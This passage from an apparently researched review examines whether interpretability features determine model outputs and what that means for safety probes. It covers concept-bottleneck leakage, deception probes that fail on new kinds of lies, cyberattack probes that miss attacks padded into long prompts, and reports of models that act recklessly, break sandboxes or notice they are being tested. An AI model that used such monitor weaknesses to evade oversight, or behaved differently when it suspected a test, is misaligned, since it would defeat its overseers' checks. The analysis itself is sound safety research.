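Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they removed different combinations of the 16 most active features and fitted a rule that adds up the features' separate effects. The rule usually did well at ranking combinations it had not seen, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, which rose to 0.996 when they added a term for every pair of features. The effects of adding features to steer a model were harder to predict. For 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.587 with separate effects alone and 0.779 with the pair terms.

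Better reconstruction did not make these predictions more reliable. Across six dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the correlation between unexplained variance and how often the rule got the direction of a change wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01 for three tasks. The team's measure of non-additivity correlated more strongly with these errors (0.27 to 0.43), though it partly measures the same errors. Every test kept the error term fixed, so the results describe how features combine when the rest of the activation is intact and don't show whether the features would be sufficient without it.

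A dictionary can also reproduce the output by a different route from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that, in a small logical network whose steps are known, these transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual penalties for using many features can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect on a prompt about capital cities. Per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version moved them all to the first layer. Features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other along the way disappeared from the analysis. Such a dictionary may still be sufficient for the output, but it would poorly predict the effect of intervening halfway through the computation.

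### What is in the unexplained part?

One possibility is that dictionaries are too small. A large model may know millions of rare concepts, and the synthetic data showed that autoencoders learn common features first. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But growth alone may not be enough. Shi and colleagues cite a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

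unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

It gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, though that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

Another possibility is that some of the activation has no sparse description. Engels and colleagues propose that activations contain a dense component, spread over too many directions for a few features to capture. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant error term in their formulas, and suggest that unstructured noise may cause it. Doubling the dictionary size cut the error by only about 3% on pure random noise, compared with about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small. Activations are therefore not mostly noise, but a noisy part could produce the floor. Curved structure could also produce it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model represents a character count along a curve, which takes many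 straight features to approximate. But as Shi and colleagues note, more features can improve that approximation, so a curve alone does not prove that there is a floor.

Training failure is the third explanation and has the most direct evidence. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in the sample. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest dictionary with them. The synthetic data had no dense or curved structure, the dictionaries were the right size, and TopK recovered almost every direction when all the features were equally common, so the other dictionaries must have failed because of how they were trained. Removing the main direction before training cut the error on the rest by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models.

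Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the activation can predict much of the error term. A dense component could cause this, but so could a training penalty that shrinks every feature. If each feature came out 10% too small, the error would be a tenth of the correct reconstruction and almost perfectly predictable.

The variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct may affect the output a lot or very little. Shi and colleagues report that, at one site, an ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the output used two. Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's activation pattern that most affects which words the model is likely to say. This part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it between two concepts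 put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether a dictionary's reconstruction preserves this part.

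## Can a model be built so that its named features determine its output?

A dictionary fitted after training leaves part of each activation unexplained, and the model may use that part. Some researchers instead design the network so that its output can depend only on named features. These features then determine the output by construction, but they can carry information not described by their names.

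### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into concept values, such as how likely it is that a bird has black wings. The second part, f, computes the output from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Two inputs with the same concept values therefore always get the same output.

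One way to build such a model is to resize one layer of an ordinary network to k units and train each unit to match a concept that people have labelled. One model built this way graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Another sorted photos into 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes. If a radiologist sees that the X-ray model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that value and the later layers will recompute the grade.

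Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels, and g learns to predict the concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns the concepts first, then f learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, with a weight that sets how much concept errors count against errors in the final answer.

| Training | Bird species misidentified | Typical error in X-ray grade |
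|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on X-rays. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. The separately trained models got 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong, or almost four per photo on average.

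### How 0.91 and 0.93 can stand for different species

Suppose a jointly trained model has to tell sparrows from crows, and its only concept is "has wings". All the birds have wings, so the true value of the concept can't distinguish them. But the model's concept value is a number between 0 and 1, so the first part can output 0.91 for sparrows and 0.93 for crows, and the second part can answer "crow" whenever the value is above 0.92. Every answer is then right, and concept accuracy is 100% because both values round to yes.

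Training encourages this. Outputting 0.91 instead of 1 adds −ln 0.91, or about 0.09, to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues gave concept errors a weight of 0.01 in their joint bird model, which would reduce that increase to less than 0.001. Telling the two species apart lowers the classification loss from 0.69, its value when the model guesses, to almost zero.

Researchers call this leakage, and it makes corrections harmful. If someone sets "has wings" to its true value of 1, the model classifies every sparrow as a crow. As we saw earlier, a single real number can encode a whole activation, so a short list of continuous values barely limits the information that passes through it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male or female and encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

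### Leakage without joint training

The same problem can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images. They trained one network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Neither concept applied to any of the images, so the second network should have done no better than 50%. It reached 69%, although the first network had not been trained to tell odd from even.

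A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves some information about what the image looks like. The score for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone correctly predicted whether the digit was odd or even 86% of the time.

A second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers, X, Y and Z, were positive, but the concepts covered only the signs of X and Y. These two signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on Z. A random yes case and a random no case therefore tie a quarter of the time, so the two signs alone can rank such pairs correctly at most 87.5% of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with only these two concepts ranked the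 pairs correctly 99.9% of the time, so it must have stored information about Z in the values for X and Y.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled unit to represent Z. The unit did not reliably learn Z, and it sometimes also held information about X and Y.

Missing concepts are likely in practice. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode that in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about the spread.

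### Measuring leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value reveals more about the correct output than its true value does. For example, if sparrows and crows are equally common, the true value of "has wings" reveals nothing about the species, but a predicted value that always distinguishes the two reveals one bit.

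Parisini and colleagues define two leakage scores. Concepts-task leakage compares how much information the predicted and true concepts contain about the output, and interconcept leakage compares how much they contain about each other. Both scores predicted well how much models' performance would differ after people corrected their concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four designs, with one training run each.

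| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value, which leaves more room for leakage. The last row is misleading because the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Training doesn't push it to encode extra information in the concepts, but they don't determine its output either. A low leakage score therefore supports a sufficiency claim only if the model computes its output from the concepts alone.

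Estimates of mutual information also depend on the predictor, as do the tests of usable information described earlier. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

### What the remedies cost

Independent training stops the second part from learning to use leaked information by training it only on the true labels. But *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that the second part then has to work with predicted concepts, which may be wrong. Sequential training avoids this mismatch, but the digit experiment used it and still showed leakage.

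Another remedy is to round every concept to yes or no, so that 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with yes-or-no concepts and independent training cannot leak. But if a concept is missing, the model can no longer make up for it. In the task with X, Y and Z, the ranking score is at most 87.5% with yes-or-no values, compared with 99.9% for the leaky model.

Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that rounding is always enough, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the data. Eight such concepts have 256 possible combinations, more than the number of bird species in the photo task. Mistakes can also carry information. If a network sometimes labels a nine as a four but never does this to an eight, a wrong "yes" for four reveals that the digit is odd. If the second part of the model learns from predicted concepts,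 it could use this information.

An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts each concept from one internal value. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also training the model to predict that value from the concept, which discourages the value from varying for any other reason.

A fourth approach allows for incomplete concepts by adding a side channel, or residual, that carries other information to the output. This improves accuracy, but the concepts no longer determine the output, since two inputs can have the same concepts and different residuals. Corrections also become less effective because the residual usually stays the same. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) make corrections more effective by learning how the concepts and the residual vary together. If someone corrects a concept,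 the model shifts the residual to the values that usually go with the new concept. This model beat competing methods on several tasks with incomplete concepts, and corrections remained effective.

### Bottlenecks in language models

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm, and used it to label a training corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to express its final activation h as a sum of three parts:

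h = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (residual)

The named part adds up one direction per concept, each multiplied by a value between 0 and 1. The unnamed part does the same with three times as many concepts, which the model learns without labels. For each token, the final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The output layer is linear, so each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

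The residual is whatever the other two parts miss, so an exact sum does not show that the concepts are sufficient, just as with a dictionary's error term. To make the concepts determine the output, the designers would have to drop the residual. They tried this on a smaller model but kept the residual because dropping it reduced capability too much.

Madsen and colleagues measured how much of each prediction goes through concepts by adding up the sizes of the contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual, ignoring their signs. After a second phase of training, named and unnamed concepts together made up 87.6% of the total, so the named concepts' share was at most that much. Ignoring signs can also hide the importance of the residual. If the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 90%, but half of the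 final logit of 2 comes from the residual.

Building Steerling-8B this way reduced its ability moderately. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%.

Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues describe a hypothetical "sports" concept that also encodes gender. They tried to limit leakage by replacing the model's concept values with the true labels about half the time during most of the first phase of training. They phased this out in the second phase because no labels are available when people use the model. To check the names, they had an AI judge rate how well the words each concept promotes fit its label, and the average was 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

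### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code without choosing any concepts in advance. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it easier for a person to work out what it does.

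They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while holding all other units at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quote, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that to the end of the string.

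Gao and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity. The circuits performed the tasks with all other units held at their average values, and removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. The sufficiency test has some weaknesses. It scores circuits on correct answers instead of agreement with the full model, and the team rescaled each circuit's logits to improve its score. In early experiments, it was much harder to find circuits that still worked when the other units took values from random texts, as causal scrubbing requires.

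The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

### Values and names

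A bottleneck without a residual guarantees that inputs with the same predicted concept values get the same output. The named concepts determine the output only if inputs with the same true concepts also get the same output, which the design does not guarantee. In the digit experiment, both concepts were false for every image, yet the model answered "odd" for some images and "even" for others. A team can look for such cases by comparing the outputs for inputs whose true concepts match, or by replacing the predicted values with the true ones and checking whether the output changes.

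A value may not match its name even when people have traced it through the network. One of the weight-sparse models predicts whether a list in Python code ends with one closing bracket or two. It uses a channel that Gao and colleagues call "nesting depth", which holds roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the length of the text so far. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens and one in 20 both give 0.05, so the model tends to close the two lists in the same way even though their depths differ.

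Gao and colleagues used this to predict the model's mistakes. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with one bracket instead of two. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

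## What follows for safety if a set of probes is sufficient, or is not?

Developers use probes to look for lies, hacking requests and other signs of danger. A probe can detect these well without being sufficient for any output. Guaranteeing that nothing harmful happens when the probes detect nothing requires more than accuracy, but the probed features don't have to determine the whole output.

| Safety claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
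|---|---|---|
| "This probe detects deception on our tests" | Accuracy on those tests | Poor scores on those tests |
| "No harmful output occurs while every probe is quiet" | One-sided determination | One harmful output with every probe quiet |
| "We have listed every feature that could drive harm" | A set that determines whether the output is harmful | Two states that agree on every listed feature, only one of them harmful |

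### When silence rules out harm

Features determine an output one-sidedly if certain readings rule out a class of outputs. For a monitor, those readings are the ones below every probe's alarm threshold. If the thresholds are t1 to tk, then for every state h in scope,

if P1(h) ≤ t1, …, Pk(h) ≤ tk, then g(h) is not harmful.

Quiet states may still lead to many different outputs, and an alarm may turn out to be false.

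Suppose that yes is the harmful answer in the three-number model, whose score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3, and that h3 stays between −1 and 1. Let an alarm sound whenever 2h1 − h2 is above −0.1. When the alarm is quiet, the score is at most −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so the answer is no. The alarm therefore catches every harmful answer, even though h1 and h2 don't determine the answer. It also gives some false alarms, such as the one at (0.5, 1, −1). If we raise the threshold to 0, the alarm no longer catches every harmful answer, because it stays quiet at (0.5, 1, 1), where the answer is yes.

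An alarm that always sounds meets the condition trivially, because it is never quiet. So a team should also report how often its probes are quiet on ordinary inputs.

Even if a set of probes is sufficient, low readings on all of them do not guarantee a safe output. If h3 is always zero, h1 and h2 determine the answer exactly, but h2 pushes the answer towards no. At (0.5, 0, 0), both readings are low and the answer is yes. Similarly, if a model refuses dangerous requests only when a refusal feature is active, a low reading on the refusal probe is the warning sign. Sufficiency guarantees that some rule separates safe readings from dangerous ones, but the team still has to find that rule.

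### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Most studies score a deception probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest examples above deceptive ones.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on three kinds of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models and tested each probe on all three. The table gives each probe's AUROC on the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

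| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe is perfect on its own kind of deception. The probe for instructed lies ranks the honest example higher about 85% of the time on statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. That probe may be detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie, because it did almost as well on the 29% to 41% of examples labelled deceptive in which the model had answered correctly despite the instruction.

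Training on more varied data can make a probe more robust. Changes of style, such as slang or sarcasm, reduced the ordinary 27B probe's performance to chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the AUROC on four other styles averaged 0.983. But this test did not vary the kind of deception.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the five probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score across two new datasets was 0.722. None scored above 0.706 on role-play. An earlier probe on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.964 on role-play, so model size may matter.

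A probe can have a good AUROC and still flag no lies at the chosen threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it did know. In Llama-3.3-70B, a standard probe at the middle layer ranked these lies well against honest answers. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the 139 lies. This is possible because the lies can score higher than honest denials and still fall below the threshold. Each of the 139 lies is a counterexample to the claim that the model is honest whenever this probe doesn't flag its reply.

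Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate cutoff for each dataset, so that each flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. None of the six detectors they evaluated this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

Much of a probe's apparent skill at detecting lies on the hazardous questions can come from wording. Nearly all the lies were denials, so a rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Their main directions came from the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On these identical replies, the directions for Llama did no better than random directions can. A different direction, based on whether the model could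 answer the question, separated the lies from the honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

A team that knows which type of deception it fears can detect it better by choosing a probe for that type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found that using the best single probe for every case improved on the baseline by only 0.032. Matching probes to types of deception raised the gain to 0.108, though this figure depends on choosing the probes after seeing the results.

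### The same attack in a longer prompt

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs without any long prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also tested a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by instructing it to classify the prompts.

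| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Probe using the highest single tokens | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 5 in a prompt of 200 tokens and about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000. The redesigned probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score. The probe in the fourth row missed no long attacks, but it also flagged most ordinary long prompts, so it is close to the alarm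 that always sounds.

These probes classify requests, not outputs, so the model may still refuse an attack that they miss. All of these detectors miss some disguised requests.

### What 3,000 quiet cases show

Suppose a team collects 3,000 cases in which every probe was quiet, checks the outputs by some other means, and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm in quiet cases is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful outputs per million quiet cases. To lower that limit to one in a million, the team would need about three million quiet cases with no harmful outputs.

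The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and all prompts from a template give the same result, the team has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 10%.

The number of cases that could have gone wrong also matters. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and every missed attack leads to a harmful output. A probe that misses 99% of attacks would then miss about 99 per million requests. A sample of 3,000 quiet cases would contain 0.3 missed attacks on average, so the probe would pass the test about 74% of the time. Testing it on known attacks would reveal the problem almost immediately.

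Testing more quiet cases does not bound the miss rate on inputs unlike those in the sample. For example, the linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones. Only a proof covering all the states in scope could remove this limitation, and such proofs exist only for small networks.

### Directions that steer without being needed

Researchers often check a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats steering as a test of whether directions are sufficient to induce a behaviour, and removing them as evidence of whether they are necessary. Steering can change the output even along a direction that normally has little effect on it. In the three-number model, adding 100 to h3 raises the score by 10 and can turn a firm no into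 a yes. But if h3 normally stays between −1 and 1, setting it to zero changes the score by at most 0.1, so a probe on h3 would miss nearly everything that leads to a yes.

In 2026 experiments on refusal and on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, steering worked with every direction tested in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, but removing the direction did not always reduce the behaviour. One direction tested in Gemma-2 was the difference between the average activations for the two classes of prompt. Removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing a direction found by logistic regression lowered the rate. A difference of averages can pick up anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as how formal they are, so removing it may remove information about formality and leave the refusal mechanism intact.

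Removing a direction comes closer than steering to testing a quiet-probe claim. Removal sets the direction's reading to zero and leaves any state that already has a zero reading unchanged. So if removal eliminated the harm in every state in scope, no state in scope with a zero reading could be harmful.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a direction that partly determines a behaviour the paper calls derailing. Removing the direction reduced derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The direction accounts for most of the derailing, but a response can still derail when the reading along that direction is zero.

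### Listing every feature

The idea that a complete list of features could make a model safe goes back to Anthropic's work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive people. They argued that being able to list all of its features would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", which would let people make claims about everything the model computes, including dangers nobody had thought to test for.

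They expected the list to include a feature for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. They had in mind a subtler claim, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained that a claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike the training data, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance. He called the idea of listing all the features vague and highly speculative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a related hope that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.

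Nobody has a sufficient set of features for a large language model. Feature dictionaries still leave a reconstruction error that can affect the output, and one named concept may correspond to many directions. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues repeatedly found a direction encoding deception, projected it out, and searched what was left. They found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these may be redundant copies or signals that the model doesn't use, but a team that monitors or removes only one has no grounds for claiming to have covered deception.

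*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* doubts that checking every feature is a good strategy unless a strong hypothesis holds, roughly that features account for everything the network computes. The textbook section *Critiques of Interpretability* argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviours more than from individual features. For example, an agent might copy a file, open a network connection and delete a log, each ordinary on its own. A sufficient set of features would still determine every step, but none of those features would have to look dangerous.

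### Probes as one safeguard among several

The case for using incomplete probes is mainly practical. They need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and Kramár and colleagues put the running cost of their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyberattacks in Gemini. In tests, a system that let the probe decide the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

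This arrangement still assumes that a low probe score means the prompt is harmless. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system accepts the prompt without running the language model on it, so any attack that scores that low gets through. Running both detectors on every prompt would catch more attacks, but only if they make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they fail on the same prompts.

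Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. One way this could happen is that a feature missing from the chosen set drives a harmful output without changing any probe reading the team monitors. This is a serious objection to relying on the probes for a guarantee, but a much weaker one to using them as an extra alarm, as long as nobody removes other safeguards because the alarm has not gone off.

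Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models use internal features alongside other evidence. The April report on Claude Mythos Preview includes measurements of the model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated. In its June report on Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from analyses of the model's internals that it was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers this kind of analysis under the reliability of the alignment assessment, which also draws on behavioural audits and monitoring of internal use. A feature that is active during known reckless actions is promising to monitor. But the claim that a quiet probe means no harmful action is occurring must also hold for harmful actions that nobody has found, and the feature may be inactive during those.

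A model's awareness of being tested also affects how far any claim extends. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to write that they might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model's internal state differs between tests and real use, 3,000 quiet test cases give no upper bound on harm in real use. A team can get a relevant bound by drawing quiet cases at random from real use and having people check the outputs, though it will apply only to the kinds of request users were making at the time.
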